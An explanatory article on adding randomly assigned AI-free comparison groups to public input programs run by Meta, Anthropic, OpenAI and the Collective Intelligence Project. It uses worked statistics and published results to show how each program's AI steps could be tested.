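# Adding AI-free comparison groups to AI companies' global public input programs

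## What is an AI-free arm, and why would a public input program need one?

A public input program is an effort by an AI developer, or on its behalf, to collect the public's views on how AI should behave. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project have run such programs since 2023. Many of the programs use language models to interview people, write the sample answers that people rank, or sort and summarise what people said. An AI-free arm is a randomly chosen group of participants who do the same task with people or fixed materials in place of the AI. Comparing this group with participants whose task includes the AI would show whether the AI changes what the public appears to want.

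Such a comparison is useful because the input process can be circular. In December 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI. A version of Claude asked the questions and chose the follow-ups. Software built on Claude then sorted the answers, and Claude picked out representative quotations. The results inform how the company builds Claude, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Claude therefore helped produce the evidence on what Claude should become, and a later version may well run the next round.

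That need not distort anything, and human interviewers influence people too. But a hundred interviewers have different habits, which partly cancel out, whereas a single model brings the same habits to every conversation, however many participants are recruited. Using AI also raises a question of authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. Yet *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI's account of a survey in which AI did much of the interpreting, concedes that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy".

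### Who runs the programs

Meta runs Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In these Deliberative Polls, organisers survey a representative sample, provide balanced briefing material, small-group discussions and a session with experts, then survey the same people again. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Meta's governance director, Jennifer Broxmeyer, describes the answers as a complement to expert advice that can inform the company's long-term approach. In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a forum on AI agents (software that acts on a user's behalf) with 503 people in India and the United States, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*.

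Anthropic first asked roughly 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave and trained a model on the resulting principles (Collective Intelligence Project, *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*). It later used AI to interview 1,250 professionals, recruited to test the method (Anthropic, 2025), and then 80,508 Claude users. To reach people who do not use AI, Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov.

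OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered others ten grants of $100,000 to run trials of democratic processes. Each trial had to involve at least 500 participants, and the results would not bind the company. In 2025 OpenAI itself asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible chatbot answers. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed some of the document's passages.

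The Collective Intelligence Project works for several audiences. OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI institute were partners in its 2023–24 assemblies and had promised to take the results into account. *Global Dialogues* describes the project's current series, which recruits people online for sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. The results go into an open dataset and are used in tests of AI models and in particular decisions by partners. The project has also joined the forum on AI agents, as it announced in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, so the families overlap.

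### Arms, assignment and margins

Suppose a school wants to know whether a spelling app works as well as paper flashcards. It draws 400 pupils' names from a hat, giving the app to the first 200 and flashcards to the rest. This is random assignment, and each group is called an arm. Because only chance decided the groups, both arms have roughly the same share of keen and reluctant spellers. If test scores at the end of term differ by more than luck would explain, the school can attribute the difference to the app or the cards.

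Some pupils given the app will never open it, and some in the card arm will download it at home. An intention-to-treat comparison keeps every pupil in the arm they were drawn into, whatever they did afterwards. It measures what happens when a school hands out the app, including to children who ignore it. Comparing the pupils who used the app with those who used the cards would lose the benefit of the draw, because the ones who kept at it are probably the diligent ones.

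Before anyone sits the test, the head teacher also decides that a gap of up to two words out of fifty, the equivalence margin, is too small to matter. Suppose the app arm averages half a word better, and scores within each arm have a standard deviation of six words. With 200 pupils in each arm, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences compatible with the data) runs from about −0.7 to +1.7 words. This is entirely inside the margin, so the school can treat the two methods as equivalent. With 20 pupils in each arm, the interval runs from about −3 to +4 words. An ordinary significance test would give "no significant difference" in both cases, but the small trial can't rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction.

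Both problems appear in an experiment by researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,465 Americans to discuss a policy in groups of three. Before the discussion, one arm spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked reflective questions, one worked through much the same questions on a written sheet, and one watched an unrelated video. By the end, opinions had moved by 0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points respectively on a seven-point scale. The researchers call these shifts "virtually identical", citing p-values of .43 and above. The averages are close, but a high p-value means only that the study did not detect a difference between the arms. A margin is needed to establish how large a difference the data rule out.

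The analysis also covers only the 1,173 people whose whole group finished, about 80% of those recruited. Reassuringly, dropout did not differ detectably between the arms, but an intention-to-treat comparison would have required final opinions from the other 292.

### Three comparisons that sound alike

Deliberative Polls usually compare participants with a no-deliberation control group, whose members answer the same questions but skip the discussions. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that Stanford's lab did this in October 2025 for a poll on AI regulation, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. Meta's forums have also used such groups. The difference between participants and the control group measures the combined effect of the whole event, including the briefing papers, the other participants, the experts, the moderation and any AI.

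Another design compares AI models with each other. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), participants discussed proposals from earlier Deliberative Polls with a randomly chosen language model, sending it between two and ten messages, while a quarter of the sample were in a control condition. Comparing the models can show that the choice of model matters, but it can't detect an effect that all the models share equally. The study included the control condition partly for this reason, since six of the twelve topics concerned how chatbots should deal with people, and merely talking to a chatbot might change someone's mind about chatbots.

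Only a comparison of AI-supported with AI-free participation tests whether the AI inside a program changes the public's input. Its relation to the ordinary control group is simple arithmetic:

effect of taking part = (AI-supported − AI-free) + (AI-free − no deliberation)

Suppose support for a proposal rises by 10 points in the AI-supported arm and by 1 point in the control group. Taking part then raised support by 9 points. If support rises by 7 points in an AI-free arm, the AI accounts for 3 of those 9 points. If it rises by 15, the AI reduced the increase by 5 points. Comparing the AI-supported arm only with the control group gives 9 points in both cases, so it cannot show whether the AI amplified or dampened the change in opinion.

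### What takes the AI's place

An AI step is any point where AI produces, selects, translates, sorts or interprets what participants see or say. For each step, the organisers of an AI-free arm can either drop it, to test whether the step matters at all, or replace the AI with something else, to test whether it matters that AI does it.

The chatbot experiment shows how much the choice of comparison arm can change the result. Before the group discussions, Li and colleagues asked people how well they understood the policy. People who had worked through the written questions rated their understanding about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than people in the chatbot and video arms, whose ratings hardly differed. With only the written questions for comparison, the study would therefore have found that AI leaves people feeling better informed, but the comparison with the video shows no such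 effect. The written questions themselves lowered people's ratings, which the researchers interpreted as people discovering gaps in their knowledge.

For most public input programs, replacing the AI is a more useful test than removing it, since interviews need questions and multilingual forums need translation. Programs therefore have to specify what replaces each use of AI, such as a human moderator for an automated one, a printed guide for a chatbot that explains the topic, or a human translator for machine translation. The choice of replacement affects what the comparison measures. A human interviewer can follow up on an interesting answer, as an AI interviewer does, so swapping the two mainly changes who is asking. A fixed questionnaire also removes the follow-ups, so a difference in the answers could come from either change.

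Organisers also have to choose what will replace the AI before they randomly assign participants. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) randomly assigned online discussions to run with or without AI-suggested messages in July and August 2025. In May 2026, it added a condition in which participants received instructions. Participants were not randomly assigned between this condition and the earlier ones, so any difference in results may partly reflect different people or a different time.

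Some AI steps take place after participants have finished. If Claude sorts the answers from both arms, comparing the arms won't show how its sorting affected the results. Organisers can have human analysts sort the AI-free arm's answers, which tests all the AI steps together. Or they can give the same answers to both people and AI, which tests the sorting alone and needs no extra participants. OpenAI did something close to the second option when a researcher and a reasoning model each drew proposals from the same survey.

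### Rules and models

Much of what is called AI in these programs is a set of fixed rules, such as timers. The platform that hosts Meta's forums has an automated moderator, which is software that runs the speaking queue, the timing and the prompts. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) calls this moderator an "AI mediator", and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* calls the platform "AI-assisted". *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, by the platform's builders Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), describes it in enough detail to separate the fixed rules from the AI. The right-hand column below shows how an AI-free arm could treat each part.

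| Part of the platform | How it works | In an AI-free arm |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking queue | Fixed rule: first come, first served, normally 45 seconds a turn | Keep |
| Prompt to a quiet participant | Timer, typically three minutes, then a ready-made text | Keep |
| Next topic | Majority vote; on most topics the software moves on anyway at 120% of the planned time | Keep |
| Prompt with a neglected argument | AI tracks which prepared arguments the group has discussed least | A human helper picks the argument |
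| Warning of abusive speech | Software scores a live transcript; a human supervisor decides what to do | A human observer listens |
| Questions for the experts | An algorithm selects from the groups' questions, or AI writes new ones that merge them | Staff select from the groups' questions |

A queue follows a fixed rule that anyone can read, whereas generative AI writes new text whose wording neither the organisers nor the participants can predict. Transcription and abuse scoring fall between the two because they rely on trained models but add no opinions or arguments to the discussion. This platform uses little generative AI, and some of that use is optional because the organisers choose whether the experts receive questions written by participants or by AI.

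The distinction affects what a trial can show. Gelauff and colleagues report that researchers in Finland randomly assigned people to discuss in person with a human moderator, by video call with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without a human moderator. The arms differ in whether a person leads the discussion, but also in the queue, the timers and whatever AI was running, so the trial is a fair test of human against automated moderation but a weak test of AI. To isolate the AI, a program could keep the platform and its rules in both arms and switch off only the steps in the lower half of the table, or hand them over to people. The software already does something similar on a tiny scale when it skips some prompts at random so that its developers can measure whether the prompts work.

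### Opinions that arrive with the participants

An AI-free arm isolates the effect of the AI used inside a program, but it cannot remove the effect of everyday AI use on the views people already hold. In interviews published by Anthropic, a student in Japan told Claude that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion". In Anthropic's survey of Americans, 54% of those who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who did not use it at all. This is a correlation, and people who were already relaxed about AI may use it more.

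Random assignment spreads heavy AI users and abstainers evenly across the arms, so earlier AI use does not bias the difference between the arms, though it still affects the answers in both. A program can at least ask participants about their AI use before assigning them, as *DeliberationBench* did, and then check whether the AI in the process changes the views of daily users and newcomers by different amounts.

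## Do Meta's Community Forums already have the right control group?

Meta's Community Forums invite some volunteers to deliberate and use others, who don't deliberate, as a control group. This group can help show whether a weekend of discussion changes people's minds, but not whether the AI played any part. The forums can recruit enough people to test that too. In 2023, nearly twice as many people turned up as the organisers had planned for, and half of them could have deliberated without AI.

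### Five forums in three years

Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran at least one forum a year from 2022 to 2025. The software history published by Gelauff and colleagues shows that the AI on the platform changed during that period.

| Forum | Countries | Took part | AI on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022, bullying and harassment in the metaverse | 32, in 19 languages | 7,863 | Live transcription, abuse scoring, prompts with neglected arguments |
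| October 2023, chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | The same |
| October 2024, AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | Nearly 900 | The same |
| November 2025, AI agents (the Industry-Wide Forum) | India, United States | 503 | Live transcription, abuse scoring, optional AI-written questions for experts; a fault hid the prompts |
| November 2025, AI glasses | India, United States | 580 | As in the Industry-Wide Forum, plus a briefing chatbot |

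The 2022 figure counts everyone the software placed in a room, so it is somewhat higher than the number who also completed both surveys. For the forum on glasses, Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026) gives a rounder total of 550 and adds that the company's product teams receive briefings on the results.

In the Industry-Wide Forum, participants were happy for agents to do repetitive, low-risk tasks but hesitated over medical and financial ones. Meta reports that they were more open to those if the user had to give final approval. They also wanted agents to ask users about their culture instead of inferring it from location or language. Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, has promised another forum with more companies for later in 2026, according to the lab. As of August 2026, the latest forum listed in the lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*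 (2026) was from 2025.

### Who got an invitation

The October 2023 forum is the easiest to examine because *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the numbers at every stage. YouGov interviewed 16,344 adults in four countries and asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. Of the 5,476 who said yes, 3,974 received an invitation and 1,502 went into the control group. Over the last weekend of October, 1,545 of the invited people (39%) took part. In the control group, 1,108 people (74%) completed the second survey.

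Everyone in both groups had therefore accepted the same offer. This is a strength, because comparing volunteers with people who had refused would have mixed up the effect of the forum with the effect of being curious about AI.

It is less clear whether people were chosen at random to receive an invitation. Chang and colleagues write that people "were assigned" to the two groups, but they don't mention a random draw when they describe the recruitment. The control group's share of the volunteers ranged from 22% in Germany to 31% in Brazil, which is compatible with a lottery that used different quotas in different countries.

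Comparing the groups' opinions from before the event gives a rough check on whether the groups differed only by chance. If they did, about one comparison in twenty would be statistically significant, or roughly two of the 36 proposals in each country. The actual counts were one in the United States, two in Spain, three in Brazil and 13 in Germany.

Selective turnout could have produced Germany's 13 even if the draw was fair, because the comparison covers only people who stayed to the end. In all four countries, participants were more opposed than the control group to chatbots that act as human as possible without telling the user, by 0.4 to 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10. In the 2025 forum on glasses, American participants were also warier than the control group of letting the AI assistant decide how people use the glasses at work or in private. Perhaps a weekend about AI appeals to people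 who worry about it. The lab could check whether the German draw was fair by comparing all 1,005 invited Germans with all 291 in the control group, since YouGov interviewed everyone beforehand.

### What the control group can show

Opinions about AI can shift within a few weeks without any forum. To allow for this, Chang and colleagues calculate a difference in differences:

effect of the forum = participants' change − control group's change

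Both groups rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), before and after the event. These are five of the results:

| Proposal | Country | Participants | Control group | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations, even without telling the user | Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | 5.75 → 5.85 | −1.15 |
| The same | United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 |
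| The same | Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | 4.43 → 3.98 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Chatbots should use past conversations if users know and can delete them | Spain | 7.32 → 8.15 | 7.33 → 7.17 | +0.99 |
| People should be able to use chatbots to help their relationships, without telling the other person | Germany | 3.16 → 3.04 | 3.88 → 3.31 | +0.45 |

The American results show why a control group is useful. Support for the secret use of past conversations fell by almost a point among participants, but it also fell by more than a third of a point in the control group, who only filled in two surveys. In Germany, the control group's drop was half as large as the participants', and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Across all four countries, 30 of the 144 differences are statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance, so the forum evidently did change some opinions.

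The estimate in the last row is harder to believe. German participants' views hardly changed, and if anything they became less accepting of secret help from a chatbot. But the control group's support fell by more than half a point, so subtracting its change from the participants' change implies that the forum made people more accepting. This is correct only if the participants' support would have fallen as much as the control group's without the forum.

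Meta's Community Forums might not have the right control group. Survey answers vary from week to week, and a group that starts unusually high or low partly by chance tends to move back towards its usual level. Five of Germany's eight significant results concern proposals on which the two groups already differed before the event. In all five, after subtracting the control group's own change, the participants moved towards the control group's starting position. Deliberation may have moderated their views, but chance variation in the first survey would produce the same pattern.

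Unequal turnout adds to the problem. The subtraction removes any steady difference between the groups, such as participants always being half a point more cautious, but not differences in how readily people change their minds. Someone willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may also have been about to read up on them and change their mind without the forum. The control group includes many people who would not have attended, and nobody knows which ones.

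An intention-to-treat comparison would avoid this by comparing everyone invited with everyone in the control group. The organisers made this impossible by sending the second survey only to invitees who had attended, not to the other 2,429. With their answers, the forum's effect on attendees would have been simple to calculate. Suppose opinions differed by 0.4 points between all the invited people and the whole control group. If the invitation alone changed nobody's mind, the 39% who attended account for the whole difference, so the forum moved them by about one point (0.4 ÷ 0.39).

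Another way to deal with self-selection is to have both groups deliberate, but on different topics, so that each serves as the other's control. Gelauff and colleagues cite a Norwegian experiment that did this on the Stanford platform. Both groups had volunteered and turned up, so neither was more eager than the other. But both had also used the same software, so this design reveals even less about the AI than one with a control group that doesn't deliberate.

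### The effect it cannot separate

Between 2023 and 2025, the lab asked people in eleven national samples whether AI had a positive impact on their lives. In all eleven, more people said yes after the forum than before. The increase ranged from 1 point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. In the United States it was 5 points in 2023 and 9 points in 2025.

This finding is welcome for a company that sells AI, and it has several possible explanations. The briefings and experts may have corrected exaggerated fears. People may have experimented at home. In 2023, the share who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points between the first and second surveys. They may also have enjoyed a well-run discussion on an AI-assisted platform and thought better of AI because of it. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart using a control group that missed all of this, even with perfect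 randomisation and full turnout.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* of April 2025 says the control group is meant to show that changes in opinion result from "the deliberative event". The control group for the October 2024 forum it describes had 1,033 members, more than the forum itself.

More recently the lab has made less use of the control group. In its report on the American half of the forum on glasses, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compares participants with the control group only before the event, and it reports opinion changes as plain before-and-after figures. Opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and decide for themselves when to record rose from 55% to 73%. In India, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) found that support for letting the glasses' AI assistant decide how people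 can use them in public fell from 62% to 50% in the Hindi-language half. Both forums asked how much people should leave to AI and used AI to help people make up their minds.

### Where the AI sits

An AI-free arm could keep several fixed rules besides the speaking queue and the timers. The software fills the rooms at random as people arrive. It mutes everyone except the current speaker, though others can cut in for 15 seconds. Before each topic, it divides the time left among the remaining topics in proportions the organisers chose. Moving on early requires a majority and at least two votes.

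In the last 15 minutes, each person can propose a question for the experts. The group then edits the questions and selects two by a Borda count, which gives a question more points the higher each person ranks it and can be tallied on paper.

AI can enter at six points, beginning before anyone logs in.

Gelauff and colleagues see generative AI as a quick way to draft agendas, which human experts would then check. In October 2023 the Behavioral Insights Team, a research consultancy, created the educational materials, and an advisory committee vetted the briefings. If AI wrote the first draft, the arguments it chose would reach every room, including the AI-free ones. Testing this step would require a second agenda written by people. Using one agenda in both arms would be cheaper but would leave the effect of AI drafting unmeasured.

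**Answering questions about the briefing.** Before the forum on glasses, participants could question a chatbot that drew only on the briefing materials and refused to discuss anything else. In the United States, 57% of participants used it, as did 85% in India. The chatbot writes a new answer for each person, so it has more freedom in what it says than anything else on this list. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading because participants chose whether to use it. For the AI-free arm, organisers could replace the chatbot with an index to the same materials and let participants send questions to a human.

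**Transcribing speech.** Participants see the live transcript only if the organisers turn on subtitles, but the next two steps depend on the transcript, so a misheard sentence can affect both.

**Suggesting neglected arguments.** The software prompts quiet individuals, and it also prompts the whole room after 20 seconds of silence. It picks each room prompt at random from up to 20 prepared texts, some of which have a gap where the AI inserts a neglected argument. The AI therefore influences which argument comes up next, though it doesn't invent the argument. Organisers can already supply their own texts, so they could remove the AI from these prompts by leaving out the gap, and the prompts would still encourage people to speak.

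**Flagging abuse.** A high toxicity score or a word from a fixed list of banned terms triggers a vote among the other people in the room, and the human supervisor receives the result. A false alarm can interrupt the discussion and cast suspicion on a speaker. Organisers could also keep the toxicity scoring in both arms instead of giving the job to an observer in one.

**Choosing questions for the experts.** The option to have AI merge the groups' questions into new ones became available in April 2025, so the forums from 2022 to 2024 ran without it.

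Between February 2025 and February 2026, a fault in the fourth step hid all the prompts from participants, but the software recorded them as shown. Both November 2025 forums took place during this period, yet the lab's report on the glasses forum lists nudging people to speak among the things the platform did. Any trial would therefore need to check what appeared on participants' screens as well as what the organisers had switched on.

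Despite the fault, which left them without the prompts, 87% of the American participants in the glasses forum found the event valuable, and over 90% agreed that the platform gave everyone the opportunity to take part. An AI-free arm without argument prompts would therefore probably run smoothly. The results don't show whether it would lead to the same opinions, because the topics, countries and other software had also changed since the earlier forums.

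One in five Americans in the same forum felt that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The prompts can't be the reason, since nobody saw them. The chatbot, the choice of arguments on the agenda, or the way the software moved people along could have given this impression. People might say the same of a human moderator, but without a comparison group there is no way to know.

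### The smallest change that would work

The organisers could keep the interviews, the invitations and the control group as they are, and add only a second draw. Before sending the joining instructions, they would randomly assign each invited person to an AI-supported or an AI-free arm, and publish how they did it.

People in the AI-supported arm would get the briefing chatbot and the usual rooms. The others would get the indexed briefing and rooms with the same agenda, queue and clock. Their prompts would contain no arguments, and a human observer would replace the abuse scoring. The platform already lets organisers set up separate groups of rooms, and its developers have built experimental modes that vary the rules for moving on. Researchers have used the platform in trials in Finland and Nepal that compared whole formats of discussion.

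Switching off the AI in, say, the second half of the rooms would be a mistake. The software fills the rooms in alphabetical order, so latecomers tend to end up in the last ones. The AI-free arm would then contain more people who arrive late, whether because of poor internet connections or busy households. Drawing lots before anyone arrives avoids this imbalance.

The expert sessions need a different solution, because participants from all the rooms normally attend them together. If AI wrote the questions, the AI-free arm would hear them too. For the trial, staff could choose the questions for everyone. Afterwards, they could give the AI the same submissions and compare its list with theirs.

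Finally, the second survey should go to everyone in the draw, including people who never showed up or left halfway. Turnout should be similar in the two arms, since both take up the same weekend. But access to a chatbot beforehand might encourage some people to attend and put others off, and if it did, only a full follow-up would keep the two arms comparable.

Adding an AI-free arm in 2023 would have required no extra recruitment. The organisers wanted 200 participants per country and got between 336 and 414, so each of two arms would have had between 168 and 207. Judging by the p-values in the lab's reports, individual ratings change with a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 4 points. A comparison within one country would then have a margin of error of about 0.6 to 0.8 points, and somewhat more because people in the same room influence each other. The forum's largest effects were only about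 one point. Combining the four countries would halve the margin to between 0.3 and 0.4 points, enough to detect an AI effect of about half a point but not a much smaller one.

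## Where does AI enter the Anthropic, OpenAI and Collective Intelligence Project programs?

Participants in Meta's forums talk to each other, and AI is peripheral to the conversation. In most programs run by Anthropic, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project, people type or click alone, in response to a survey form, another participant's comment or text from a language model. Language models have come to supply a larger share of this material. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans wrote and voted on principles for Claude, and no language model took part until the training began. In 2025, Claude interviewed 80,508 people, and OpenAI's models wrote the answers that another 1,000 people ranked.

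### A constitution from the public

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a constitution, a list of written principles. A language model judges possible answers against the principles, and its judgments become training data. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried letting the public write the list. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They turned away people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

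Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which cut down on duplicates. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed repeated, hateful, nonsensical and irrelevant statements and reworded some unclear ones, leaving 275.

Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups. It placed people on a two-dimensional map according to how they had voted, then looked for clusters. One group was almost twice as large as the other. To stop the larger group from deciding everything, the researchers scored each statement like this:

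consensus score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 79% of all participants support it, but its score is 0.475, below the cut-off of 0.723. If 90% and 81% agree, the score is 0.729, just above the cut-off. The researchers chose this cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

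People did the rest of the work by hand. Two researchers independently split the statements into separate ideas, three merged similar ones, and the team rephrased the results as instructions beginning "Choose the response that". The team then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, with the same data, settings and random seed. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, the public's model showed less bias than the other on all nine social dimensions tested and did equally well at language and mathematics. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

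The study shows that a public input program can produce usable rules without a language model. The grouping software followed a published formula, and the researchers released the votes, so anyone can repeat the calculation. A new study could use this procedure as its AI-free arm and let a language model suggest or merge statements in the other arm.

The organisers would still influence an AI-free arm. Seven of the 21 statements that Huang and colleagues posted to start the voting drew on Anthropic's constitution. They doubt this affected the outcome, since only the first few voters were likely to see those examples before other statements were added. In pilots without examples, participants were confused and proposed things that a constitution can't change. Rather than drop the examples, a repeat could give both arms the same ones, so that any influence would be equal.

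### Claude's interviews and YouGov's survey

By late 2025 Anthropic had also given Claude much of the researchers' job. In its test on 1,250 professionals, Claude drafted the questions for the 10-to-15-minute interviews from the researchers' goals, and staff edited them. Anthropic also wrote its hypotheses about each group of professionals into Claude's instructions. Follow-up questions can then lean towards the expected answer, as they can with human interviewers, who often know what the researchers expect to find too.

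The much larger study in December 2025 took one week and covered 159 countries and 70 languages. Claude asked a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups. It then assigned each person's main hope to a single category and their concerns to as many categories as applied, and rated their overall feeling about AI on a seven-point scale.

The follow-ups probably changed the results. Many people first said they wanted to be more productive. When Claude asked what that would make possible, some of them talked about cooking with their mother or reading more books. Anthropic reports that 19% of interviewees mainly wanted to do better work and 11% mainly wanted free time. Without the follow-ups, some of the 11% would presumably have counted as wanting to do better work. The follow-ups may well give a more accurate picture of what people want, but that picture depends on when the interviewer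 decided to probe, and the same model made that decision in every interview.

The Anthropic Public Record, the company's survey of the general public, took place at almost the same time. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. It drew separate samples for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, aiming for about 1,000 people in most of them, then weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents chose their top three hopes from a list of 17, marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them, and rated how worried they were. The survey had no follow-up questions to ask or open answers to interpret, so it didn't need AI for either task.

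The survey doesn't work as the AI-free arm of the interviews, as the figures on jobs show. In the survey, 64% of Americans were worried about job losses, whereas only about 25% of the North Americans Claude interviewed raised jobs or the economy as a concern.

Part of this roughly 40-point gap must come from differences in who answered. The interviewees were active Claude users, and in Anthropic's survey the figure for people who used AI at work every day was only 54%. If Claude users resemble those daily users, the difference in who answered accounts for about 10 points.

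The questions differed even more than the people. Survey respondents saw job loss on a list, and anyone who chose at least "somewhat worried", the second-lowest point on the scale, counted as worried. Interviewees had to bring it up themselves when asked how AI might develop contrary to their vision, after they had described what they hoped for. Claude then classified their answers as fitting the category or not. The remaining 30-point difference could come from the wording, the question order, the interviewer or the classification, and more data of the same two kinds would not show how much each contributed.

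A randomised trial within one panel would. Anthropic could ask YouGov to draw a new sample and assign each person to one of these arms:

- **Claude interview.** Claude asks the set questions in a text chat and chooses its own follow-ups.
- **Human interview.** A person does the same in the same chat window, with the same guide and time limit.
- **Fixed questionnaire.** The same open questions appear on a form, each with one standard follow-up, such as "What would that make possible for you?"

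Comparing the two interview arms would show the effect of having Claude ask the questions, and comparing the human interviews with the questionnaire would show how much adaptive follow-ups matter. Everyone would also fill in the survey's tick-box questions afterwards, including people who refused the interview on learning who or what would conduct it. These answers would link the interviews to the Public Record and give the analysts some data on people who dropped out.

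Human coders and Claude would each classify the transcripts from all the arms, so that differences in classification aren't mistaken for differences between the arms. Where possible, the coders should see only the participants' words, because an interviewer's style can reveal which arm a transcript came from.

With 1,000 people in each arm, the margin of error for a concern that a quarter of people mention would be about 4 points. The trial would need 3,000 people, about 6% of the number in the first Public Record. Anthropic recruited the 1,250 professionals through outside platforms, so the interviewer doesn't depend on people who already have a Claude account. The company also plans to repeat the survey regularly and extend it beyond the United States, and could add the trial then.

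### Two of OpenAI's ten grants

In 2023, OpenAI chose ten projects from nearly 1,000 applications to receive $100,000 grants. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly all of them used AI, for instance to chat with participants, transcribe speech or summarise data. Some participants felt nervous about AI helping to write policy and wanted to know when and how the organisers used it.

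Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used a chatbot to put people's values into words. They tested the method on 500 Americans with three deliberately divisive requests to a chatbot, including one for advice about abortion. Their chatbot interviewed each participant about what mattered in answering the request, then wrote a "values card", a short description of what the person would want the answer to attend to. Participants reviewed their cards, then judged which of two cards was wiser in a particular situation. These judgments formed a network, with each link leading from one card to another that people considered wiser.

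About 89% of the participants felt well represented, which is a strong result, but no comparison group received cards from another source. People may like a fluent description of their values even if they would have described them differently. In an AI-free arm, participants could answer the same questions on paper and then write their own cards, or a human interviewer could write them. New participants would then compare cards from both arms without knowing which arm each card came from. If they preferred the AI's cards mainly because those were better written, editing the human cards for style should narrow the gap.

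The Collective Dialogues team used AI later in the process. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team developed rules for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. Each set of rules took two weeks, involved at least 1,500 Americans and cost around $10,000. In the first round, people wrote answers to open questions and voted on one another's answers. Software picked the answers with the broadest support across demographic groups, and GPT-4 turned them into draft rules and estimated how well the participants' answers justified each rule. The organisers chose which rules to keep, experts revised them, a second group of participants commented, and about 1,000 new people voted.

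Between 75% and 81% supported the final rules. OpenAI reports that the team found combining AI with human decisions made the process efficient while the public still saw it as trustworthy. Across the sessions, 75% of participants said they tended to trust it. But everyone took part in the version with AI, so that figure could have been higher or lower if people had written the first draft.

This process would be unusually easy to test. A few people could draft rules from the same popular answers that GPT-4 received, and the experts could revise both drafts. The organisers would then show each of the 1,000 final voters one version at random. The margin of error on the difference in support would be about 5 percentage points. Only the drafting would need repeating, not the first round of public input.

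### Ranking answers for the Model Spec

In its August 2025 study, OpenAI used AI both to prepare the material participants saw and to process their answers. About a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States. All had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot and ranked four possible replies to each.

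The requests were synthetic. A model first generated different opinions about the ideal reply, then wrote replies to match them (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). This gave people real differences to choose between, but limited the choice to opinions the model had generated. If the model left out a view common in Kenya, Kenyan participants could describe it in their comments but could not rank it first.

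Participants also rated six ready-made criteria for a good reply, from −10 to 10, and could add criteria of their own. Nobody else saw or rated these additions. When Hitzig and colleagues later used all the criteria to score replies, they gave each one a weight:

weight = average rating × fourth root of the number of people who rated it

A ready-made criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as a participant's own criterion with the same rating, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. This is a reasonable way to reward ideas that many people have endorsed, but participants could not endorse the criteria that others wrote.

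An AI-free arm could rank replies written by people with differing views on the subject. The two arms would then rank different replies, so comparing their rankings directly would mean little. To compare the arms, OpenAI would need to ask both the same questions at the end, such as whether they supported each of ten possible changes to the Model Spec.

OpenAI compared the public's preferences with the Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same four replies according to it. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time on average. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, a random ranking would have scored 50%.

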